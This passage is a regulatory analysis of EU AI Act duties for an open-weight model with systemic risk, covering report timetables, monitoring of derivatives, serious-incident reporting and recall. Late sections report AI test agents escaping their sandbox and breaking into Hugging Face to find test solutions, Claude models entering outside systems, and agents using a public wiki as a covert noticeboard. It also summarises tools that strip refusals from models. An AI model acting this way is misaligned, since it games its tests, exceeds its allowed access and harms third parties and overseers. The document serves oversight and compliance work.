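The company must give the AI Office its first Model Report by the day of the upload, 1 February 2027. If the example model is among the company's most capable models on the market, an updated report is due at least every six months, so the first update is due by Sunday 1 August 2027. If the company allows the 20 business days that the Code considers enough for most evaluations, it should start testing by Monday 5 July.

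Sending an update early changes when the next one is due. If the company uploads version 1.1 in June 2027 and sends the AI Office a full update with it, the next update is due that December.

There are three exceptions to the six-monthly update:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
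- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

None of these cancels the duty to update the report when new facts undermine the case for release. The company could skip the update due on 1 August if it planned to publish a stronger model on 20 August, unless the example model had scored above 52 in an outside test in July.

The six-monthly updates may also lapse once the company has released stronger models, because the example model will then no longer be among its most capable. But copies may keep spreading after that, and the company will have to notice by itself when something calls for an update.

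The Framework has a separate timetable under the Code. Signatories must assess it every 12 months from the day they place the model on the market, even if the model hasn't changed, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is inadequate or that they are not following it. The company's first assessment is due by 1 February 2028. The company must check whether its procedures suit the way people use its models now and will probably use them over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed those procedures.

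These dates don't bind a company that hasn't signed the Code, but the passages of the Guidelines that METR quotes call for continuous assessment under Article 55. That assessment may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals. A company that tested its model only once, before release, would have little evidence of continuous assessment to show the Commission.

### Whether fixed weights can change

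The first exception seems to fit open-weight models well. Every copy of the original file is identical, so if the company trains no new version, it may want to tell the AI Office in July 2027 that nothing has changed.

The Code's wording makes this difficult. The exception concerns the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances, and doesn't mention its weights. Measure 7.6 says these can change through, for example, "access to additional tools" or increased inference compute. The Code's definition of "model" also covers versions with access to different tools. So the model, as the Code defines it, can change while its weights stay the same.

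Suppose that in April 2027 volunteers publish a free program that lets the example model search scientific papers and check its own answers. With the program, the version without refusals scores 55 instead of 48. Adding the 8-point margin for measurement error gives 63, which is over the limit of 60. The company has to reassess the model and update its report, even though it has not trained or published anything new.

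Such a jump is plausible, since web search was one of the main sources of improvement when Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss in biology. A search tool can also supply knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data, so it could weaken one of the few safeguards that remain in place after the weights are released.

The company probably cannot disregard a widely used tool just because someone else supplied it. It could argue that "affordances" means only what the provider makes available, and that another person's program is part of that person's system. The Act does treat models and systems separately, but Measure 7.6 also names changes in the model's "integrations into AI systems" as grounds for an update, and the Code defines use to include use by others. The Code's recitals also ask signatories to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the other software around a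 model and the computing resources available to it. The company's argument is stronger for an obscure program that it had no reason to know about.

Better elicitation is a slightly different case. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts or fine-tuning. If researchers reach 55 this way, the model could arguably have done so all along, and the company measured it badly. The company might then still rely on the exception for unchanged capabilities, but this would help it very little, because improved evaluation methods and evidence that an assessment was materially inaccurate are separate grounds for an update.

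Several small gains could take a model past the limit without the company noticing. If the limit is 52 and better methods raise the score from 48 to 50 in one year and to 53 in the next, neither increase looks large, but the second takes the model over the limit. The company should compare each new result with the limit and the original assessment, not just with the previous score.

Read literally, the exception also applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances "have not changed", so even a change that is not material enough to require an immediate update would rule it out. A popular open-weight model that gains new tools every month would rarely qualify. The AI Office may well overlook trivial changes, since the Code asks for effort in proportion to the risk, but a provider that wants to use the exception should first rerun its tests with the best publicly available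 tools.

### Downloads and derivatives on public hubs

To find out which versions and tools people use, a provider can start with the hubs. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face provides basic data on each model, including its downloads, creation date and descriptive tags. But it gives only the running total of downloads, so researchers had to record the totals each day from September 2024 for *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025). The company in the example should do the same from the day of the upload, or it won't be able to tell a sudden rise from steady growth.

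Open models are downloaded in very large numbers, but a few models account for most of the downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open models, which people and their software downloaded more than 3 billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* finds that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads, and that 52 of 4,121 models were the starting point for 80% of fine-tuned versions.

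This concentration makes monitoring more manageable. The company can't test thousands of altered versions, and Casper and colleagues list evaluation on that scale as an unsolved problem. But it could test the 20 most popular versions, which probably account for most downloads. That would be a sensible way to look for flaws that affect many ordinary users. It would help less against deliberate misuse, because a version with only 40 downloads could be one that a criminal group made for itself.

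Altered versions make up a substantial part of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pre-training and 4% to compressed ones. About 7% go to models that have been altered two or more times. These figures cover many kinds of model, most of them much smaller than the example model, but they suggest that testing only the original weights would miss much real use.

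Download and derivative counts do not directly measure how many people use a model. The firm in Lyon may download the model once and serve 100,000 people with it, while an automated testing system downloads the same files every night without serving any users. *The ATOM Report* identifies derivatives by a tag that names the parent model, so it misses those uploaded without it.

### Versions with the safeguards removed

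The most detailed evidence on misuse concerns "uncensored" models, whose makers have deliberately removed the refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms and the complete output of 15 prolific accounts. From the 17,727 candidates this produced, GPT-5 identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

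Removing a model's refusals became much easier in November 2025 with the release of Heretic, a tool that does it with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. A signatory that had chosen the arrival of such a tool as a trigger point would clearly have reached it when Heretic was released.

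10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use these models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. About 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a service that supplies ready-to-run models, while only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A provider that counts only Hugging Face downloads could therefore miss an important route by which its model reaches applications.

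These results need some caution. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The search also left out private repositories, models that people host themselves, and the Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee. The results may also be less applicable to models with systemic risk, since 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. The example model is far larger, so fewer people can alter or run it, but those who can are likely to have more money and skill.

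*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. This figure is not directly comparable with the similar 10a Labs total for originals and copies. Lin and colleagues included GPT-J, an early model whose developers never trained it to refuse requests, while 10a Labs counted only models from which somebody had deliberately removed safety behaviour. The 10a Labs definition is more useful for the company in the example, because it captures how often people undo the kind of safeguard that the company relies on.

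### Government tests

Public weights let government institutes test a model again long after its release. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

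The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), one of their tests measured how far a model could get towards exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code. K3 was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks.

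A provider should treat such results as part of its own monitoring. A finding that refusals don't work would undermine any case for acceptance that relied on them, whoever made the finding. The narrowing gap is also relevant to the estimates that signatories must give of when their models will reach the next risk tier. Under Measure 3.5, they are asked to use their best efforts to gather information for these estimates. But an institute tests particular versions with particular tools, and its results show what a model can do, not how many people use it for attacks.

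### Private use

None of these sources captures private use. A company that runs the model on its own network, or a person who runs it on a rented machine, need not publish anything. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* notes that a watermark may help a developer track harmful images that people share, but can't reveal what they create in private. Private use is normal and mostly harmless, and privacy is a common reason for choosing open weights, but it also hides the few users who concern the AI Office most.

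Developers of closed models don't publish much about the effects of their models either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which developers scored 15% on average for transparency about downstream impact, their lowest-scoring area. The report suggests gathering information from distribution channels, since developers of open models may be poorly placed to track impact. Model hubs and cloud companies can see more than the original developer, but they can't see use on private machines.

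A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose ten groups are using copies of the example model for serious crimes, and each has a 5% chance of leaving a public trace that the company would find. The chance that the company finds none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It could complete its first Framework assessment in February 2028 without knowing of any misuse, even though all ten groups were still active.

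Most of the evidence isn't public, so the company can't fix this by searching harder. It can learn more by monitoring developments that change what the model can do, such as new tools, fine-tuning methods and stronger modified versions. People who make these often publish them, and the company can reproduce them on its own copy of the model. If a retest then gives a score above 52, the company has grounds to reassess the model even if it has seen no misuse.

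## Serious incidents: what must be reported, and when a provider knows enough

Misuse of a downloaded model is often discovered only when it harms somebody. By then the victim, the police or a security firm has the evidence, and the provider may be among the last to hear of it. Article 55(1)(c) still requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

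### Which harms count

The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunctioning of a system that directly or indirectly leads to

- a person's death or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption in the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
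- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's Guidelines apply the same list to general-purpose models. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters (copying them out of secure storage, whether by a thief or by the model itself). The Commission reasons that such breaches can affect the provider's duties to reduce risk and protect the model. A provider could ask the Court of Justice to reject this addition. It would have less to gain from challenging the list itself, because without the list the Act has no definition of a serious incident for models.

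The example model's published weights can't be stolen because they are already public, but the company would have to report the theft of its private version, which doesn't refuse requests and has had extra training in biology.

It is less clear whether a breach is "related to the model" when an attacker uses a downloaded copy against someone else's network. The Code's chapter by Samwald and colleagues is more explicit. It requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it, so the victim can be anyone.

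A harm on the list doesn't have to be a systemic risk. One death is enough, and on the wording of Article 3(49), an infringement of fundamental-rights law doesn't even have to be serious. Suppose the assistant built by the software firm in Lyon gives an insurer's policyholders worse answers if they have foreign names. If that breaks EU discrimination law, the maker of the underlying model may have to report it, even though it affects one insurer and a few hundred customers.

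DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The Code reduces the burden somewhat. The detail required in a report depends on the severity of the incident, and a signatory can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first incident. Signatories don't have to file a separate report for a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, but they must take near misses into account when they assess risk.

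### Deadlines and the reporting template

The Act's only deadline for these reports is "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories a fixed number of days for the initial report, except in exceptional circumstances.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
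| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The days run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. They appear to be calendar days, because the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. A company that learns on a Friday evening that its model was involved in disrupting a power grid would therefore have until Sunday to report it.

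Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks after the initial report. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The signatory also sends these reports to national authorities where applicable.

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields follow the Code's list of information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would make reporting consistent and transparent and help providers keep their commitments under the Code.

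act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* remarks that one would expect the template to have a clear field for the status of a report: initial, intermediate or final. The Code's list also omits the date on which the provider became aware of its model's involvement, although every initial deadline depends on that date. A careful provider should add both. The Commission asked for comparable details in a draft form for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), which has fields for the type of report and the date of awareness.

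### The separate duty for high-risk systems

That draft form is for reports under Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Those reports go to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of the model reports first to the AI Office.

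One event can require both reports, and neither replaces the other. If a hospital's triage system runs on a copy of the example model and contributes to a patient's death, the maker of the triage system reports under Article 73 and the maker of the model under Article 55. However, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Until those rules apply, the model's provider may be the only company with a duty to report such a death under the Act.

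The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly does not cover Article 55(1)(c), as the law firm Freshfields also points out. It is still somewhat useful to model providers because the two articles' reporting duties cover the same harms. For example, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft judges harm to property partly by how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. A provider can argue from the same test, but the AI Office may not accept it.

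### When the clock starts

A signatory must report a serious incident if it establishes a causal relationship between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood".

The Code's wording leaves a small gap. Suspicion is enough to require a report, but the deadline runs from awareness of the model's *involvement*. If the police tell the company that attackers had a copy of the example model on their server but that nobody knows what they did with it, the company knows the model was involved and only has to judge whether it probably contributed. If the police only think that the attackers used the model, the company could argue that it isn't yet "aware" of any involvement and that no deadline has started.

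That argument would leave the rule about suspicion with very little effect, since a provider could suspect its model for months without facing a deadline. The Code also calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment and reduction of systemic risk. The better reading is that the reporting period starts once the provider reasonably suspects that its model was involved and contributed to the harm.

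How high a probability counts as a "reasonable likelihood" is unsettled. Suppose investigators conclude that an attacker ran an open-weight model offline and that only three public models, each from a different company, were capable of the attack. With no other evidence, each company should put the chance that its model was involved at about one in three. If "reasonable likelihood" means more likely than not, none of the companies reports, even though one of their models was certainly involved. If one in three is enough, all three report to the AI Office, and two of the reports are wrong.

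Two wrong reports seem the smaller problem. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company can write that its model is one of three candidates. But with the lower threshold, a popular model would be a candidate in a great many cases, and the AI Office would have to sort through reports that contain little more than a newspaper story. A provider could reasonably require some evidence that points specifically to its own model before reporting, unless the harm is very serious and there are few candidates.

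Causation is also a matter of degree. An attacker might use the model to find the flaw that let him in, or only to correct the grammar of a phishing email. If that email tricked an employee into giving up a password, the words "directly or indirectly" make it hard to exclude the model's contribution entirely. But if any other model, or a dictionary, would have worked as well, the company can reasonably argue that its model did not lead to the breach.

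### Whether a provider may stay unaware

Since the deadlines depend on what a provider knows, a provider without logs might prefer to know as little as possible. Measure 9.1 of the Code is meant to prevent this. A signatory must consider the methods it already uses to monitor its model and also review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell people who modify, build on or use the model about any direct reporting channels, to make it easier for them to report incidents.

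Samwald and colleagues explain that this work has to start before an incident because the relevant information is often scattered, and part of it may have been lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears what happened. In the example, most of that information is on other people's machines. The company can't preserve those records itself, but it can publish advice on what to save, such as the exact model file, the settings, and the input and output text. The firm in Lyon would then know what to keep if something went wrong with its assistant.

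The Code doesn't say how often a signatory must search. Suppose a signatory searches the news every 14 days, and a newspaper names its model in a story about a disrupted port the day after a search. The signatory finds the story 13 days later and reports it two days after that. This meets the two-day deadline, but the AI Office receives the report 15 days after the story appeared. A daily automated search for the model's name would cost almost nothing and cut the delay to about three days.

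In such a case the company would probably not have broken the deadline, which depends on actual awareness. It could, however, have broken its commitment to have "appropriate" processes for tracking incidents, with resources that match their severity. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act also supports this reading for companies that haven't signed the Code. It says a provider should "without undue delay keep track of the incident" as well as report it. A recital helps interpret the Act and doesn't create a duty on its own, but this one suggests that slow searching can itself be undue delay.

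Providers have an incentive to hide their reporting address, because each credible message makes them aware of a possible incident and may start a reporting deadline. A competitor that hides its address receives fewer messages and so sends fewer reports. act legal compares the promise that a report is not an admission with the rules on data breaches, where notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the promise will hold. The AI Office could help by questioning providers of widely downloaded models who send no reports at all.

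### What a provider without logs can report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the other two follow in later reports as they become available.

| Item | Due in the initial report | What the company can supply about a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Start and end dates | Yes | Usually yes, from the victim, the police or the press; estimates are allowed |
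| 2. Harm and victims | Yes | Usually yes, from the same sources |
| 3. Chain of events | Yes | In part; victims can describe what happened on their own systems |
| 4. Model involved | Yes | Its own model's name, but perhaps not the altered version |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Yes | Only what others share, such as recovered weights or saved prompts |
| 6. The provider's response | Yes | Yes |
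| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Root cause analysis, with the model's outputs, the inputs and any failed safeguards | No | Rarely, unless somebody saved the inputs and outputs |
| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring | No | Public traces and its own paid service only |

The company can complete items 6 and 7 by itself. For items 1 to 5 it depends on other people, who may have no duty to talk to it. Item 8 is the hardest to complete, and also the most useful for preventing a similar incident, because it should explain which output caused the damage and how the user obtained it.

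Under the Code, signatories provide all this "to the best of their knowledge" and record in the report any information they lack. This protects a company that has no logs to consult, but only if it has tried to find out what happened, since signatories must also investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. The company could ask the victim for the recovered files and run the same task on its own copy of the original model to see whether it refuses. If it does, and a version without refusals completes the task, the company has a likely cause, though not the actual conversation.

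The final report must cover all nine items, but it can contain only what the provider was able to find out, so even this report can have gaps. A hosting company that left item 8 blank would have to explain why it hadn't checked its own records.

### A disruption of critical infrastructure in September 2027

On 20 August 2027, attackers enter the control network of a regional water company and destroy the software in its pumping stations. Eighty thousand households lose their water supply for four days, and the water company has to replace much of its control equipment. Investigators later find model weights on a server the attackers had rented. They compare them with the example model's public files and conclude that the weights are a fine-tuned version of the example model. On Wednesday 1 September, they tell the company that made the example model about their finding.

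Assume that the company still has to report incidents involving copies that strangers have altered. Its dates under the Code are as follows.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 September | The company learns that an altered copy was involved |
| 3 September | Deadline for the initial report |
| 1 October | Deadline for the first update, four weeks after 3 September |
| 29 October | Deadline for the second update |
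| 31 October | The company resolves the incident |
| 30 December | Deadline for the final report, 60 days after resolution |

The twelve days between the attack and the investigators' call don't count toward the reporting deadline, provided the company had no earlier reason to suspect its model. If a newspaper had named the example model on 25 August and the company had read the story, the initial report might have been due on 27 August.

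The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption was irreversible. The water came back after four days, so the provider could argue that it was not, and that the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach applies instead, giving it until Monday 6 September. But the water company had to replace equipment, so the disruption might still count as irreversible. Two days is too short to settle that question, and the provider can avoid it by reporting by 3 September.

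On that day the company can give the dates, the number of households and the investigators' outline of the attack. It can name its model, say that an unknown person altered it, and describe the recovered weights, though it has not seen them. It can also recommend that the AI Office warn other water companies. If the investigators want to keep details secret, the company may omit them only to the extent that other EU law requires it to.

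By 1 October, the company may have received and tested the recovered weights. If the attackers also left the program that connected the model to the network, with a week of saved commands, the company could write most of a root cause analysis without any logs of its own. If they wiped everything on the server except the weights, it could show only what the altered copy was able to do.

There is some doubt about how such an incident can be "resolved", since others may still have the altered copy. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. This definition doesn't require every dangerous copy to disappear. Otherwise the company would have to send the AI Office 13 updates a year for as long as anybody kept the file. But the company can't declare the incident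 resolved on 4 September merely because it has no access to the attackers' copy. It first has to assess the model's risks in light of the attack and do what it still can to mitigate them.

Nobody has to report this incident under Article 73. The attackers assembled their own AI system, and the high-risk rules don't begin until December 2027 in any case.

### How investigators link misuse to an open-weight model

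The investigators in the invented example were lucky to find the weights. In two real cases from 2025, the evidence was in the malware's code. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025 that emails to government bodies carried a program it called LAMEHUG. The program sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and received Windows commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. The team linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian hacking group, but there was little doubt about which model was used because its name was in the program's code.

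LAMEHUG used the model through Hugging Face's online service, not on the victim's computer, so any logs of the requests were with the host. The host was in a better position to see and stop the misuse than Alibaba, which had published the weights. The model was probably too small for Article 55 to apply, because a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 50 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

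In August 2025, the security firm ESET described PromptLock, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write scripts for ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment). The model ran locally through Ollama, so OpenAI had no log of its use. Again, the model could be identified from the code. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and ESET had not seen it used in an attack.

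A provider that accepted the PromptLock story without checking it could have suspected an incident when there was no victim. This is a reason to report early, state any doubts, and correct the report later. It is also a reason to check who made a malware sample before treating it as evidence of harm.

Attribution of this kind works only when the attacker leaves the model's name in code that somebody else obtains. 10a Labs could find the 411 malicious applications on GitHub because their makers had published them. Someone who plans an attack with a downloaded model but writes the code himself leaves no such trace. The known cases therefore overrepresent malware that calls a model while it runs, and nobody can tell from them how often people misuse open-weight models in other ways.

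### What the intrusion at Hugging Face showed

A case from July 2026 shows how much logs help. OpenAI was testing how well its models exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages to get from the test environment to the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the solutions to the test. Hugging Face used logs to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agent's actions.

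OpenAI ran these models on its own systems, but Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm first. It detected the intrusion in the week before OpenAI disclosed its models' role, according to LaPresse's *Usa, OpenAI denuncia incidente “senza precedenti”* (2026). Logs help a provider meet a reporting deadline only if someone examines them in time.

Apparently prompted by the events at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems, according to Hardwareluxx. The models got in through weak passwords and access points that required no login. Before the review, Anthropic had records of these intrusions but did not know they had happened. If the Code's deadlines depend on actual awareness, they began only when the review found the intrusions.

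If a stranger had downloaded an open-weight model and run it against Hugging Face, Hugging Face could still have reconstructed the same actions from the evidence it held. But no company could have searched its own records for the rest of the evidence. Without a recovered server or a revealing piece of code, investigators might never have traced the incident to the model's maker.

The sources disagree about how promptly the EU heard of the intrusion. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. But Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, as 高 reports. A private briefing differs from a formal incident report. According to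 Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, but whether it met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when the report arrived.

OpenAI did not report two other events, according to Euractiv. In one, agents used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The agents had identified themselves as OpenAI systems, which made attribution much easier than it would be for an open-weight model trained to give another name. ABC Color also reports that a Commission spokesman, commenting on the wiki case in September, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived.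 If Euractiv is right, OpenAI's report concerned a different incident.

The other event concerned RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it couldn't confirm the attempts, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

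Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, and notes that the Act isn't clear about how severe an incident must be. The narrow reading is defensible for these two events. Unwanted edits to a wiki aren't obviously serious harm to property, and a failed attempt to exploit a flaw looks more like a near miss than a serious breach. But in both cases outsiders drew attention to what a company's agents had done on its own systems. If a regulator depends on providers to judge severity, it will hear least about the events they consider minor.

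Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the view that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model partly supports this view, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 115 weighs against it, since it refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission representative says the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the intrusion at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

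This dispute matters to the company in the example only until 1 February 2027. If its model escaped from a test in December 2026, the company could argue that it had no duty to report. Once the weights are public, the model is on the market, and an attacker's use of a copy is not the company's research. The exemption also might not cover the company's later tests of its private version without refusals, because the Commission treats the provider's versions as one model throughout the model's lifecycle.

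## Correction, withdrawal and recall after release

In the hypothetical attack on the water company, the provider of the example model had September and October 2027 to find corrective measures for a model that anyone had been able to download since February. If the provider repeated its tests with the attackers' methods and the model now scored above the provider's limit for cyber-attacks, the most drastic measures available would be withdrawal and recall.

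### Two terms that the Act defines only for AI systems

Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent further supply of an AI system in the supply chain. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return to the provider, take out of service or disable an AI system that deployers already have.

The Commission's original proposal, which Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* reproduces, mentioned only the system's return to the provider. Return makes sense for a physical product, but someone who sends back a file can keep a copy, so the final wording suits software better.

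The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, although Article 93 also uses them for models. The definitions can be applied to models by reading "model" for "system", but taken literally, they would then leave the student's copy in the example out of a recall, because the student is not a deployer. A recall is meant to reduce the risk from copies in use, so it makes more sense to include everyone who has a copy.

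### What the Commission can request and what signatories have promised

The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out three kinds of measure that the Commission may request from a provider where "necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to mitigate risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
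- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation before requesting a new safeguard under the second point, but not before requesting a recall under the third. It would be odd for the harsher measure to require less evidence. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was necessary without testing the model or having strong evidence from elsewhere.

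The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it.

National authorities have more direct power over high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, if a provider fails to correct a formal fault, such as missing documentation, in time, the authority itself takes measures to restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system. Article 93 only lets the Commission ask the provider to act, and gives it no power to order a hub or a user to delete a copy.

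Providers also normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, because the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. A model as popular as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would be downloaded another 1.4 million times in those two weeks.

Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. These can include stopping the supply of a model. The Commission must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and evidence that on first examination shows an infringement. The power is most useful in the first hours after an upload, when few people have copies. It may not help if a model turns out to be dangerous even though its provider followed every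 rule.

Signatories of the Code have promised to act without waiting for a request. The acceptance test in Measure 4.2 continues to apply after release. A signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if the risks are no longer acceptable, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be.

The Act does not expressly require a provider that hasn't signed the Code of Practice to recall a model on its own initiative. Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply with the Act, but Chapter V has no equivalent. Any such duty would have to follow from the general duty to mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b).

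### What each step reaches

The company in the example still has seven options in September 2027.

| Step | Closest legal term | Whom it reaches | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting its own download page | Withdrawal | People who would have downloaded the model there | Existing copies and mirrors |
| Asking hubs to remove copies | Withdrawal | Visitors to the hubs that agree | Other hubs, file-sharing networks and private copies |
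| Changing the licence | Restriction | People who get the model under the new terms | The rights of earlier recipients |
| Publishing a corrected version | Mitigation | Users who update | Old copies |
| Warning companies that build on the model | Mitigation, or recall if it asks them to stop using the model | Companies that see the warning and act on it | Everyone else's copies |
| Supplying filters or detection tools | Mitigation | Users who install filters, and possible victims who install detection tools | Unfiltered copies |
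| Closing its hosted service | Withdrawal and recall | All its customers | All downloaded copies |

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that generates conversations between up to four voices, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, it announced that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Within days, other people had put copies of the code and the larger version of the model back online. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of a smaller version.

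Microsoft (2025) wrote in an earlier version of the notice that it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could never have met that condition for copies other people had saved, and the later version omits it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, shows how little removing a model can achieve in the longer term. Researchers had found that people used it to make explicit images and that it could produce child abuse imagery. The company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, while safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum thought their questions had prompted the removal. A volunteer mirror was online by 7 September, and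 in November 2025 Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page listed it with 2.36 million downloads.

Both models are far below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so these were not recalls under Chapter V. At 200 gigabytes, a model the size of the example would be harder to mirror, but commercial hosts and file-sharing networks can handle that. Deleting the page also removes the place where users would look for a warning. The company would do better to delete the files and leave a notice, as Microsoft did with its code.

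Hubs don't necessarily remove a model on request. After a takedown request over Runway's page, Hugging Face marked the page as having disputed rights and waited for a formal legal request, as the discussion *Legal issue(s)* shows. The company in the example would have a weaker claim than a rights holder whose licence forbids copying, because its licence allows anyone to host the model. It would have to rely on the hub's rules or goodwill.

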